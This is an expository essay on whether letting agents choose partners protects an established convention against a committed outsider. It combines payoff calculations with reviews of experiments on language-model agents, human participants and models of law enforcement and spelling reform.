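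- It finds a new stranger at once and at no cost, but doesn't recognise strangers it has met before.
- A match earns 5 points and a mismatch earns nothing.

Each new stranger brings 0.1 mismatched rounds on average, and 0.1 + 0.9*L* rounds in total. The share of mismatched rounds is therefore

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*L*) = 1 / (1 + 9*L*).

| Length of a good partnership (*L*) | Mismatched rounds | Average loss per round |
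|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10% | 0.50 points |
| 2 rounds | 5.3% | 0.26 points |
| 3 rounds | 3.6% | 0.18 points |
| 5 rounds | 2.2% | 0.11 points |
| 10 rounds | 1.1% | 0.05 points |

The loss falls by about nine-tenths as partnerships lengthen from one round to ten, and just over half of that fall comes with the second round. Longer partnerships don't help an agent that can't leave. If it has to spend *L* rounds with every stranger, it mismatches in 10 percent of rounds whatever *L* is.

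The right to leave also helps B users. Suppose an agent switches to B, stays ten rounds with each B user it meets and leaves each A user after one. It matches in about 53 percent of its rounds, although only a tenth of strangers use B. With one-round partnerships it would match in 10 percent. Longer partnerships therefore reduce what an A user loses by meeting B users, but they also reduce what it would lose by switching to B, from 4 points per round to about 2.3, which makes a split between A and B more likely to last.

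The assumption that 10 percent of strangers are outsiders hides a further problem. A users in good partnerships are not looking for partners, while outsiders that A users keep leaving are always available. Let *b* be the outsiders' share of the population and *q* their share of strangers. Suppose also that outsiders leave every partner after one round to reach as many agents as possible. An A user then spends *D* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*L* rounds with each partner on average, so only one A user in *D* is meeting someone new in a given round. This gives

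*q* = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*D*).

With *b* = 10 percent and *L* = 10, about 41 percent of strangers are outsiders, and an A user mismatches in 6.5 percent of its rounds rather than 1.1 percent. If outsiders stay with one another when they meet, as everyone else does, they make up about 23 percent of strangers, and the A user mismatches in 2.8 percent of its rounds. If outsiders that keep moving make up more than about 15 percent of the population, most strangers are outsiders, and a learner that judges the population by the strangers it meets will mistake B for the majority convention.

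A test that allows agents to leave should therefore record the outsiders' share of strangers, their share of the population, and whether agents can recognise someone they have already left. An A user that remembers ten outsiders by name loses one trial round to each, or ten in total, unless they can return under new names. An A user without this memory continues to lose trial rounds as long as it meets strangers.

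### Why the usual naming game cannot test protection

In most experiments on committed minorities, agents have none of these three abilities. In the standard naming game, as described in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), each meeting pairs two agents at random, and agents store the words they hear but not who said them. Flint Ashery and colleagues based their language-model experiment on this game. In *Indirect tipping*, the prompt lists the outcomes of an agent's last three meetings but, by design, omits how the population is organised and how agents are paired.

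This design can test how an agent responds to what it has recently seen, but not whether partner choice protects a convention. Letting agents decline meetings wouldn't change that, because an agent that can't tell its partners apart would decline A users and outsiders in equal proportion, and B's share of its meetings would stay the same.

Anonymity rules out protection here only because each partnership ends after one meeting. The agents in Russell and colleagues' experiment also know nothing about strangers, but they can keep a partner that has proved reliable.

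*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* cites Flint Ashery and colleagues as evidence that a committed minority can also tip conventions in populations of AI agents. So far this evidence covers only populations whose agents can't choose their partners.

### Language-model agents that choose their partners

A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 let language-model agents choose or leave partners, but they tested cooperation rather than convention change. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight agents played a public goods game for 16 rounds. An agent that cooperated paid 5 cents for each neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. After each round, agents saw the last action of a neighbour and decided whether to drop the tie, or saw that of an unconnected agent and decided whether to add one. The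 models were small, freely available versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-3.

In groups with two agents of each model, Mistral agents cooperated at least 94 percent of the time and Phi-3 agents at most 37 percent, yet the other agents failed to cut off the Phi-3 agents. If the two Phi-3 agents had kept ties only to each other, agents would have averaged at most four neighbours. The average ended at 5, 5.75 and 6.5 on the three types of network tested. This shows that an option to drop partners doesn't guarantee separation. It doesn't prove that language models are bad at avoiding unwanted partners, because the agents could review only a few ties in 16 rounds. Fardnia and colleagues allowed rewiring in every condition, so their results can't show what difference it made.

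*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave players a narrower choice. Two teams of three played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and players could end a match and move on to a new opponent. The paper lists its limited treatment of partner selection as a weakness.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose between an institution whose members could punish or reward one another and one without sanctions. One agent, running OpenAI's o1-mini, joined the sanctioning institution in the first round to encourage higher contributions. By the third round, after other members had punished it, it argued for staying away. This is one illustrative case, but it shows a language-model agent avoiding enforcement by choosing whom to deal with.

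*Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) came closer to the format game. Ten agents running small open-weight models tried to agree on one of ten made-up labels. A controller, rather than the agents, decided who met. It compared the agents' probabilities of choosing each label, which the agents themselves could not see, and paired only those with similar preferences.

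Saab and Abdallah compared this with two forms of random matching. One kept the same agents active in each round and shuffled their partners. The other kept only the number of pairs and also drew the active agents at random. Each condition had 126 runs in which agents remembered past meetings:

| Pairing | Runs ending in full agreement | Pairs of agents with the same label at the end |
|---|---|---|
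| Similar agents only | 21 | 40% |
| Same active agents, random partners | 31 | 51% |
| Random active agents, random partners | 78 | 85% |

Pairing similar agents kept the population divided, but much of the effect came from agents that had no partner. Under the similarity rule, the agent left out longest in each run went an average of about 133 of 200 rounds without a meeting, compared with about 20 when the active agents were chosen at random. Similarity could still keep a population divided when everyone had a partner in every round. A test of partner choice also needs a comparison in which everyone has a partner, because an A user that meets nobody keeps format A too.

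The study had an open start, and its main comparisons varied pairing, memory and the mix of models, not the number of outsiders. There appears to be no published experiment in which language-model agents that can choose or refuse partners face an outsider promoting a rival convention, with either an open or an established start.

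## When the outsider changes the rewards

An outsider with few committed agents can still give the rival convention, B, a higher payoff by rewarding B or fining A. Partner choice then weakens the incumbent convention. Under random matching, an agent that leaves the majority fails to coordinate in most of its matches, which keeps A users on A even if they would all earn more on B. Partner choice prevents these failures, so a few A users can survive among many B users, and a single A user can also leave a large A majority as soon as B has the higher payoff.

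### What it takes to move one agent

The figures in this part are calculated from the format game's payoffs, not taken from experiments. Suppose a match on A earns 4 points, a match on B earns 5, and a share *x* of the population uses B. Under random matching, an A user earns an average of 4(1 − *x*) points per meeting and a B user earns 5*x*, so A users do better to stay with A until *x* passes 4/9. If 10 percent of agents use B, an A user averages 3.6 points and a B user 0.5. A whole population can therefore remain on A even though everyone would earn more if all used B.

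With free choice of partner, an A user always meets other A users and earns 4. If it finds a B user willing to deal with it, it can change partner and format together and immediately earn 5. Whether it gains by switching no longer depends on the share *x*, because one willing B user is enough.

Fines work similarly. Suppose both conventions again yield 5 points per meeting, and the operator of the trading platform deducts *f* points from an agent each time it uses A. With 10 percent B users and random matching, A earns 4.5 − *f* and B earns 0.5, so A users keep using A as long as *f* is below 4. When agents choose their partners freely, an A user earns 5 − *f* and a B user earns 5. An A user then has a reason to switch to B if *f* is greater than the points lost in finding a new partner divided by the number of meetings with that partner.

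The platform's fine reaches every A user, so it is unavoidable enforcement. Avoidable enforcement reaches only agents that interact with the enforcer. Suppose the 10 percent who use B are the enforcers and can fine only the A users they meet. Under random matching, an A user meets an enforcer in one of every ten meetings, so the fine must exceed 40 points for the A user to gain by switching. With free choice of partners, the A user never meets an enforcer and is never fined, however high the fine is.

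The same comparison for four measures, with both conventions otherwise paying 5, gives these thresholds in points:

| Outsider's measure | Random matching, 10% B users | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for every meeting in which an agent uses A | More than 4 | More than the search cost |
| Bonus for every match on B | More than 40 | More than the search cost |
| Fine for using A with an enforcer | More than 40 | No fine is enough |
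| Compensation to a B user for each mismatch | More than 4.4 | No amount up to 5 is enough |

Under random matching, a bonus has to be ten times as large as a general fine to have the same effect, because a lone B user rarely gets a match and so rarely collects the bonus. With free choice, the two are equally effective. Compensation for mismatches is nearly as effective as a general fine under random matching, but it has no effect on agents that can choose their partners, since they have no mismatches. An outsider facing agents with partner choice should therefore change what agents earn from successful meetings.

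Most agents can choose some of their partners but not all. Suppose an agent chooses its partner in a share *h* of its meetings and gets a random partner in the rest. If 10 percent of agents use B, the agent switches to B when the general fine exceeds 4(1 − *h*), ignoring search costs. This threshold is 2 for an agent that chooses half of its partners and 1 for an agent that chooses three-quarters. If A yields 4 and B yields 5, the agent switches without a fine once it chooses more than about 76 percent of its partners.

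Agents can also only partly avoid enforcement when they cannot refuse meetings with enforcers. Suppose 5 percent of an A user's meetings are with enforcers, who use B and fine it 10 points each time. The A user earns 5 × 0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 4.25 points per meeting. If it joined a group of B users, it would match in every meeting, including those with enforcers, and earn 5. Even without the fine, it would gain 0.25 points per meeting by moving. A right of refusal therefore matters more when agents can also move to the rival group, because an agent can then earn more with B even if B users it cannot refuse make up less than half of its meetings.

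### When a better-paid convention is out of reach

These thresholds assume that B users accept newcomers, have room for them and can be found. Acceptance is usually the easiest condition to meet, because a B user with a free place gains 5 points from a new partner that uses B. If every B user refuses, A users can still start their own B group. Two that switch at the same moment earn 5 each instead of 4, but they have to agree to switch first.

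Room for more partners matters when agents have several partners and their rewards add up. An A user with 15 partners at 4 points each earns 60 per round. It needs 13 B partners to do better, so one willing B user is no longer enough. But newcomers also add room. If each agent can have three partners, a newcomer takes up one place and offers two new ones to the agents that follow.

An A user can lose more by searching for a B user than by paying the fine. Suppose an A user has secure partners but cannot recognise B users, and one stranger in ten uses B. If it switches to B and tries strangers, it will have nine mismatches on average before it finds a partner. If it keeps that partner for *L* rounds and then has to search again, it earns more by switching when 5*L* > (5 − *f*)(*L* + 9), or *f* > 45/(*L* + 9).

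| Rounds with each B partner (*L*) | Fine needed to move an A user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 |

Long partnerships therefore make a convention easier to overturn by fines, although they reduced the losses from trial rounds for agents that wanted to keep it. The fine needed to make an agent switch to B also falls as others switch. If half of the strangers use B, an agent that keeps partners for ten rounds switches at a fine of about 0.5. A fine high enough to make the first agents switch is more than enough for the rest, and the outsider can lift it once everyone has switched, because nobody then gains by going back to A.

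An agent must also be able to change its partner and its format at the same time. In the 2019 experiment, a group of learners kept using the lower-paid convention because changing only the partner or only the format earned them nothing. Agents that learn by simple trial and error can therefore keep a badly paid convention for a long time. Agents that can reason about both changes at once, as language models can in principle, don't have this limitation.

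### Efficient and risk-dominant conventions

In the format game, the better-paid convention is also the safer one to try, because a mismatch pays nothing to either side. The two can differ when mismatches cost one side more than the other. Corten (2009), in *Co-evolution of Social Networks and Behavior in Social Dilemmas*, used a game with these payoffs to the agent:

| | Partner plays LEFT | Partner plays RIGHT |
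|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays LEFT** | 20 | 0 |
| **Agent plays RIGHT** | 10 | 14 |

LEFT is the efficient convention because everyone earns more when all play LEFT than when all play RIGHT. RIGHT is the risk-dominant convention because an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to play either expects 12 from RIGHT and 10 from LEFT. For example, LEFT could be a rich data format that fails completely if the other side doesn't support it, while RIGHT could be a plain format that still gets part of the order across.

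LEFT becomes the better choice only when more than 58 percent of an agent's partners play it. Jackson and Watts (2001), in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, recall that Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, showed in 1993 that populations whose members occasionally make mistakes end up on the risk-dominant convention in the long run. The 58 percent threshold explains this result. In a population of 100 in which everyone meets everyone, overturning RIGHT takes about 58 agents playing LEFT by mistake at the same time. Overturning LEFT takes only about 42 playing RIGHT by mistake, which is far more likely when mistakes are rare.

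Risk dominance should matter less when agents choose their partners, because they can avoid the mismatches that make LEFT risky. Models in which agents move between locations support this. In Jeffrey Ely's model, which Jackson and Watts summarise, an agent that moves to an empty location and plays the efficient convention there soon attracts others. *Endogenous Movement and Equilibrium Selection in Spatial Coordination Games*, by Tassier, Barr and Hagmann, likewise found that letting agents move greatly raised the chance of reaching the efficient convention.

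### Why theories of chosen partners disagree

Jackson and Watts object that moving to a new location lets an agent cut all its ties, form new ones and switch conventions in a single step. Many real agents change their relationships one at a time. In their own model, each link has a cost for both sides, and a period goes like this:

1. A random draw selects one pair of agents. If they have no link, they form one if at least one of them gains and the other doesn't lose. If they have a link, either can cut it.
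2. One agent chooses the convention that would have paid best against its current partners' last actions.
3. All agents play with everyone they have a link to.

Agents make occasional mistakes in both decisions. Jackson and Watts asked which outcomes would still occur in the very long run if mistakes became extremely rare. The answer depends on which links are worth their cost:

| Links worth their cost | Long-run outcome |
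|---|---|
| All, including mismatches | Everyone uses the risk-dominant convention |
| Matches on either convention, but not all mismatches | Everyone uses the same convention, which can be either one |
| Matches on one convention only | Everyone uses that convention |

(There are exceptions when one user of a convention is enough to make all its partners want to switch, or when all agents can end up without links.)

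The surprising result is in the middle row, where a convention can last even if it is neither efficient nor risk-dominant. Suppose 50 agents all use A, which pays 4, while B pays 5 and each link costs 1. If two agents play B by mistake, the others cut their links to them, and the two link to each other. Further mistakes can add members to this group one by one. A group of A users can form and grow the same way in a population that uses B. Each change needs only two mistakes to begin, so neither convention has the advantage. If every agent had to deal with every other, it would take about 22 simultaneous mistakes to replace A and about 28 to replace B, and only B would last in the long run.

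In this model, partner choice helps a lower-paying convention survive, whereas in the arithmetic above, A users leave as soon as they can earn more elsewhere. The results differ because Jackson and Watts's agents never plan to change their partner and their convention together. An A user that considers a link with a B user expects a mismatch and turns it down, even if B pays slightly more. To get these agents to leave A, the outsider has to push the value of a match on A below the cost of the link, which in the example takes a fine of more than 3 points.

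Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005) reached a different result in *Network formation and social coordination*. Their agents coordinate on the risk-dominant convention if the cost of a link is below a threshold, and on the efficient one if it is above. The result also holds if both sides have to propose a link, or if an agent can refuse one. The two theories agree when link costs are low, because agents then keep even partners who follow the other convention, so partner choice makes little difference.

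The disagreement about costly links probably comes from how much an agent can change at once. Fagiolo (2002), in *Coordination, Local Interactions and Endogenous Neighborhood Formation*, points out that Goyal and Vega-Redondo's agents see what everyone is doing and can choose among all possible sets of partners, while Jackson and Watts's agents can add at most one link per period.

Corten's payoffs show why this favours the efficient convention. Suppose each link costs both sides 12 points. Mismatched links then lose points, so agents keep only matching ones, which earn 8 points each on LEFT and 2 on RIGHT after the link cost. An agent that can replace all its partners at once does better with LEFT as soon as a fifth of the others play it. Without link costs, it would keep all its partners, and 58 percent of them would have to play LEFT before it did better by playing LEFT too. Link costs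 therefore make it easier for a small group to spread an efficient convention, provided agents can reconsider all their partners together.

The theories also cover different periods. Jackson and Watts find that a population divided into two groups doesn't last, because a single mistake can start shifting members from one group to the other. Corten notes that the division can persist if there are no mistakes, and argues that these short-run predictions are more informative about many real situations. A trading system that runs for a few years may be split for its whole lifetime even if theory predicts eventual agreement.

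A higher payoff doesn't always decide which convention agents adopt, even when they choose partners freely. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) simulated reinforcement learners that chose whom to visit and whether to act aggressively or give way. Two conventions avoid conflict: hosts give way to visitors, or visitors give way to hosts. Each convention won about half of the time when agents visited others at random and the payoffs were symmetric. When agents learned whom to visit, they usually settled on hosts giving way, often even where the payoffs favoured the other convention.

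A host that gives way attracts more visitors, and these visitors learn to be aggressive. Partner choice thus favoured the convention that made agents attractive to visit, although large differences in payoff reduced this effect. A format that makes suppliers easy to approach could spread for the same reason, even if suppliers earn less with it. The simulation started without a convention and had no outsider, so it doesn't show whether partner choice would displace an established convention.

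### People who choose their partners

Two experiments let people choose their partners in games with an efficient and a risk-dominant outcome. Neither experiment started with an established convention or included an outsider. They show which convention people reach when one pays more, but not whether people would leave an established one.

Corten and Vincent Buskens ran the first experiment with 192 participants, mostly students, in groups of eight. Each group played for 15 periods, and each participant took part in two groups. In each period, participants could propose one new tie or cut an existing one. They then accepted or rejected proposals from others and played LEFT or RIGHT with all their partners. Some groups played the game shown above. Others played a riskier version, in which RIGHT paid 14 against LEFT and 16 against RIGHT. Having *t* ties cost 6*t* + *t*² points.

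Of the 46 groups with complete data, 15 settled on LEFT and four on RIGHT. The other 27 did not all agree on one action, and only two of them split into separate groups of five LEFT players and three RIGHT players. In the last period, 92 percent of participants played LEFT in the less risky game and 67 percent in the riskier one. In computer simulations of the same conditions, where agents always chose the best response to their partners' last actions, an average of only 31 percent had played LEFT at the end.

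People did better mainly because most of them started with LEFT, and because they needed fewer of their partners to play it before they switched to it themselves. Most switched when between 40 and 60 percent of their partners had played LEFT, even in the riskier game, where it was the better choice only above 73 percent. The level of risk had no clear further effect once Corten and Buskens accounted for first-period choices.

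The cost of ties also made LEFT more attractive than it looks in the payoff table. A participant with seven LEFT partners earned 49 points per period, or 140 minus 91 for the ties. In a group that played RIGHT in the less risky game, a participant could earn at most 16 points, with four partners. Three participants could profit by leaving such a group together and playing LEFT with one another, since each would have earned 24 points.

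Participants could change their ties in every condition, so the experiment can't show that partner choice produced the efficient outcome. In *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, Frey, Corten and Buskens found that experienced participants also reached the efficient convention on fixed networks. People may prefer efficient conventions whether or not they can choose their partners.

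Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, did make this comparison. Participants chose an effort level from 1 to 7 in each of 30 rounds. Each person's reward depended on the lowest effort among the people they interacted with, and higher effort used up more points. Each person earned 130 points if everyone chose 7 and 70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another member chose 1 earned only 10. Everyone choosing 7 is the efficient convention, and everyone choosing 1 is the risk-dominant one.

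In half the conditions, everyone interacted with the whole group. In the others, two people interacted only if both agreed, and each person's earnings were proportional to the share of the group they interacted with. Participants could see everyone's past choices.

| | No partner choice | Partner choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort, groups of 8 | 4.00 | 6.85 |
| Average effort, groups of 24 | 1.78 | 6.83 |
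| Group earnings per round, groups of 8 | 630 | 913 |
| Group earnings per round, groups of 24 | 1,493 | 2,444 |

With partner choice, nine of the ten groups of eight reached the highest effort within ten rounds. The comparison for groups of 24 used only three groups per condition, but the difference was large in all of them. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), reports that the effect also held with changes to the payoffs and to what participants could see.

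These results contradict the usual theory of rare mistakes. Riedl and colleagues had calculated that the only long-run outcome, with or without partner choice, was for everyone to interact and choose the lowest effort. The calculation did not account for people excluding partners who chose low effort. In groups of eight, participants excluded a partner with lower effort than their own in 24 percent of cases, and in 39 percent if that partner had the lowest effort of all their partners. They excluded partners with equal or higher effort less than 1 percent of the time. After being excluded, low-effort participants raised their effort in more than 70 percent of cases, and most still wanted to interact with the person who had excluded them.

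About half of the participants who dropped a partner earned less in the short term. In a group of eight, a participant who chose 7 could raise their earnings from 10 to 111 points by dropping the one partner who chose 1, but with two partners who chose 6, dropping both would lower earnings from 110 to 93. Participants who lost earnings could still gain later if the excluded person raised their effort and came back. By the end, nearly everyone was interacting with everyone else.

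The ability to refuse partners therefore helped spread the better-rewarded behaviour. In the previous section's examples, refusal protected A users from outsiders. If B brings higher rewards, B users can turn away agents that still use A, which gives those agents a reason to switch. An outsider could encourage this by rewarding its followers for dealing only with one another.

However, most participants in the groups with partner choice chose the highest effort in the first round, so those who excluded others still had plenty of partners. A group that had already settled on the lowest effort would be harder to change. In a group of eight where everyone earned 70 points, two people who chose the highest effort and interacted only with each other would earn 130/7, or about 19 points each. Five people would have to leave together for each to earn more than 70, and in a group of 24, 14 would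 have to. This is the same problem of room as before, since a better reward per partner doesn't help an agent that loses most of its partners by leaving.

### Varying rewards in a test

No published experiment appears to compare what happens with and without partner choice when an outsider changes the rewards in a settled population. Researchers could run one using the same method as the search for the critical mass. They would start with everyone on A, keep the number of B users fixed, and raise the fine until half of the runs end with B in general use. They would then repeat the search with partner choice.

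If agents can change their partner and format together, partner choice should raise the critical mass but lower the critical fine. If partner choice raises both, agents are probably keeping their old partners when they try B, or their old format when they try new partners. Researchers can check this by letting agents change both in one decision in some runs and only one at a time in others.

The fine should come in two versions, one for every use of A and one only for using A with an enforcer. Both should reduce an A user's average reward by the same amount under random matching. For example, if 10 percent of agents are enforcers, a 2-point fine on every use of A is equivalent to a 20-point fine on each use with an enforcer. Any difference between the two versions once agents can choose partners then comes from their ability to avoid enforcers.

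Researchers should also extend some runs after removing the fine. If the population stays on B, the outsider needed to enforce the fine only during the change. If agents return to A, possibly because they kept partners that were ready to use it again, the outsider would have to keep the fine in place.

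## Sanctions, laws and official rules against an established practice

A fine on format A changes what suppliers do only if someone identifies those still using A and makes them pay. Authorities rarely see every transaction, so they depend on other people to report offenders, bring cases or punish on their behalf. Users of A can therefore avoid enforcement only if they can avoid those people.

### Laws that depend on reports

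The economists Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, modelled a law that business partners help to enforce. The behaviour could be tax evasion, which each person sets at a level between 0 and 1, and the law caps it at a level *L*. One round goes like this:

1. Each person chooses a level without knowing who their partner will be.
2. A random draw pairs people up.
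3. The authority inspects a small share of the pairs. In the others, a partner who obeys the law can report one who breaks it.
4. A law-breaker who is caught pays a fine and has to come down to *L*.

Law-breakers don't report anyone, because an investigation would expose them too.

A person who would privately prefer level θ, but ends up at level *B* with a partner at level *B*′, loses

*a*(*B* − θ)² + (1 − *a*)(*B* − *B*′)²,

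plus any fine and any harm from other people's behaviour. The second term makes the behaviour resemble a convention, since partners do better when they match. The smaller *a* is, the more matching matters. (Acemoglu and Jackson use "norm" for the behaviour people expect of one another, whether or not anyone punishes departures from it.)

When many people break the law, few are able to report violations, so breaking it is safer. The same law can therefore lead to either full compliance or widespread law-breaking, unless the fine is very high.

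In a second version of the model, each generation deals with the one before it, so a practice is already established when the law changes. If the authority suddenly sets a cap far below what everyone is used to, an older person who reports a young partner forces that partner down to the new cap and spoils a good match, so older people don't report. Young people expect this and ignore the law. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that, if inspections are rare and people care mainly about matching, the whole first generation breaks the law and so do some people in later generations. If the authority lowers the cap in small enough steps, every generation obeys.

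An example calculated from the model's payoffs shows why small steps help. Everyone starts at 0.5 and cares only about matching, the authority inspects 5 percent of pairs, and the fine is 0.3:

| New cap | Loss from obeying | Expected loss from staying at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 0.090 | 0.020 |

Young people obey a cap of 0.4 but ignore a cap of 0.2. The authority would need a fine almost six times as high to reach 0.2 at once, but it can get there with the original fine in three steps of 0.1. After each step, partners also start to help enforce the law, because someone who is now at 0.4 gains by reporting a partner who goes back to 0.5.

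People in the model can't choose their partners, but in one extension they meet someone of their own type with some probability and a random partner otherwise. The higher this probability, the more people break the law, because law-breakers more often meet partners who can't report them. Suppose 60 percent of people obey and the authority inspects 5 percent of pairs. Under random matching, a law-breaker pays the fine about 62 percent of the time. A law-breaker who meets only other law-breakers pays it 5 percent of the time, so the fine would have to be about 12 times as high to have the same effect. A platform that relies on trading partners to report format A would likewise lose most of its enforcement power once A users could find one another.

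The platform could respond by paying for reports and not punishing A users who report others. Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that rewards and amnesties both increase reporting. An A user's partners would then have a reason to report it, so dealing only with other A users would no longer protect it. Long partnerships might still protect it if a good partner is worth more than the reward.

The evidence for the model is mostly indirect. Acemoglu and Jackson cite 2014 figures in which tips led to the detection of 42.2 percent of frauds and law enforcement agencies detected 2.2 percent. These figures show that authorities depend on reports, but not that people report less when a law is too strict. Their example of gradual change is smoking bans, which they say began in places such as restaurants and bars and later reached offices. Without a comparable place that banned smoking everywhere at once,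 the example can't show that the bans worked because they were gradual.

### Laws that offer a way out

In other models, a law can change a custom even if hardly anyone uses it. Aldashev, Chaara and colleagues (2010), in *Using the Law to Change the Custom*, studied villages where a local judge settles disputes by custom and a state court applies a law more favourable to the poor. The custom is already in force when the law arrives, so this is also an established start. Each period has four steps:

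1. The local judge announces a custom *v*, where 0 is best for the rich and 1 is best for the poor.
2. Disputes arise between rich and poor villagers, and the judge applies the custom.
3. The poor villager accepts the ruling or appeals to the state court, whose decision is uncertain.
4. The village excludes anyone who appeals from its communal life.

A poor villager accepts the custom if

*Y*(*n*) + *u*(*v*) ≥ ω + E*u*(court) − *c*.

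Here *Y*(*n*) is the benefit of belonging to a community of *n* people, and *u*(*v*) is the value of the judge's ruling. On the other side, ω is what the villager can expect from life outside the community, E*u*(court) is the expected value of the court's ruling, and *c* is the cost of going to court.

The judge prefers the custom that suits the rich, but also gains prestige from a larger community. A better law makes leaving more attractive to the poor, so the judge may offer them more to keep them. Aldashev and colleagues call this the magnet effect. A law can therefore improve the position of the poor even if few of them go to court, so a small number of cases doesn't show that the law has failed.

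The law can also make the custom harsher. The judge considers how many people a small concession would keep in the village. Suppose it would have kept two people before the reform. If the better law leaves more people undecided, so that the same concession would now keep five, the judge has reason to concede more. If it would now keep only one, the judge has reason to concede less. New jobs can have this second effect if they go to people who would have left anyway and not to the rest of the poor.

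Aldashev and colleagues illustrate the magnet effect with inheritance in the Senegal river valley. Islamic law, which serves as the formal law in this example, gives a daughter half of a son's share, but custom gave daughters no land. Women did not invoke the religious rule because they feared losing their family's protection, including the right to return to their father's land after a divorce. As more women went to school and found work outside farming, families began to compensate daughters with other transfers, though not with the prescribed half share. This fits the model, but the underlying survey of 16 villages did not measure how willing women were to invoke Islamic law, so education and paid work may have changed the custom without the law having any effect.

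### Why one law fails and the other works

The two models make different assumptions about who has a reason to use the law:

| | Acemoglu and Jackson | Aldashev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law binds | Everyone | Those who take a dispute to court |
| Who can invoke it | A partner who obeys it | Someone whom the custom disadvantages |
| Cost of invoking it | A worse match, if the partner is used to the old behaviour | Exclusion from the community |
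| Who responds to the threat | Everyone who might break the law | A judge who wants to keep members |

In the first model, people used to the old behaviour have no complaint against it, so no one helps enforce a strict law. In the second, poor villagers do have a complaint, and the law gives them an alternative.

The basic format game is closer to the first model. A match on either A or B earns 5 points, so no A user has a reason to ask the platform for help against the others. That would change if A cost small suppliers more to run. They could then threaten to move to a platform that uses B, and the large suppliers might offer to share the cost of A or accept B as well.

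Partner choice therefore protects a convention when its users are content with it, and puts pressure on it when it harms some of them. The remaining members can reduce this pressure by refusing to deal with anyone who seeks outside help, as the villagers do, but exclusion also makes the community smaller and less valuable to those who stay.

Both papers also contain an argument for moderate reform, but the arguments differ. Acemoglu and Jackson recommend small steps that can eventually lead to a strict law, because each step changes what people expect of one another. Aldashev and colleagues find that a permanently moderate law can serve the poor better than a radical one if every departure badly hurts those who remain and people dislike the court's uncertainty. Under other conditions in their model, a radical law or no law is better.

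### Spelling reforms in two centuries of books

Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, compared changes with and without an authority behind them. They tracked 2,541 changes of spelling, grammar and vocabulary in about five million English and Spanish texts published between 1800 and 2008. The paper calls these changes of norms, but most are conventions in the plain sense. They fall into three groups:

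- Spanish spellings that the Royal Spanish Academy changed in 1815, 1884, 1911 or 1954, such as *quando* to *cuando* (23 words).
- American spellings that dictionaries promoted, such as *center* for *centre* (900 words).
- Changes that no authority directed, such as the shift from *-se* to *-ra* in the Spanish past subjunctive (1,618 cases).

Amato and colleagues fitted one model to all three groups. Each year, a share *c* of writers is committed to one form. Of the others, a share γ follows the institution, and the rest use each form as often as they find it in existing texts. If *n* is the new form's share and the committed writers favour the old form, then under an institution that promotes the new one

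*n*(next year) = (1 − *c*)(1 − γ)*n* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The distance between *n* and its final level shrinks by the factor (1 − *c*)(1 − γ) each year. The last column of the table uses this factor to calculate how long it takes to halve the distance:

| Change | Institution's strength (γ) | Committed writers (*c*) | Years to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy reforms | 0.2 | 0.006, for the old form | 3 |
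| American spellings in dictionaries | 0.02 | 0.003, for the old form | 30 |
| *solo* to *sólo* ("only") | 0.003 | 0.02, for the new form | 30 |
| *-se* to *-ra* | Near 0 | 0.005, for the new form | 140 |
| British to American words | Near 0 | 0.002, for the new form | 350 |

The changes also unfolded differently. Academy spellings changed abruptly in the year of each reform, and the transition took about as long in 1815, when the data include 59 books, as in 1954, when they include 2,774. Dictionary spellings spread more smoothly and word by word. For example, *behavior* overtook *behaviour* almost a century before *behaviors* overtook *behaviours*. In the subjunctive, *-ra* rose gradually across all verbs, from about 20 to about 80 percent of uses in two centuries.

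The speed of a change alone doesn't show an institution's influence, because institutions and committed writers have the same effect on speed in the model's formula. The dictionary spellings and *sólo* changed equally fast according to the fitted values, although in the model dictionaries drove the first change and mainly committed writers drove the second. The timing of the academy's changes is better evidence of its influence, because words from four different reforms each shifted abruptly in the year of their reform.

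In the reform year, however, the new spelling already accounted for 42 percent of uses on average. Some of these uses may come from writers who adopted the reform immediately, but the academy probably also confirmed changes that were already under way. Amato and colleagues included only changes that succeeded, so their data can't be used to estimate how often an academy's reform fails. The groups also contain different kinds of change, and replacing a letter may be easier than giving up a verb form.

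Writers could ignore the academy, and the old spellings never quite disappeared. According to Amato and colleagues, they survived mainly in reprints and historical works. The data don't record which writers and publishers worked together, so they can't show whether anyone kept using an old spelling by working only with others who preferred it.

### Agents that enforce a rule from outside

An authority can also write a rule and leave its enforcement to the population. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, built such a system with reinforcement learners that gathered berries on a map. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one type was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent gathered it, other berries began to yield only 1 point. This delay made it hard for agents to learn which berry caused the harm.

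In some populations, the simulation marked any agent that ate the poisonous berry, and the others could see the mark. Agents could punish one another with a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. If the target was marked, the user also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Punishing therefore raised an agent's score only if at least 57 percent of its targets were marked, so the agents had to learn to aim well and read the marks.

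Other populations also had a pointless rule against eating a harmless berry. Agents in these populations learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably than those with only the useful rule, and did better in the middle stages of learning. In the version published in 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues explain that the pointless rule gave agents more practice in enforcement, which helped them enforce the useful one.

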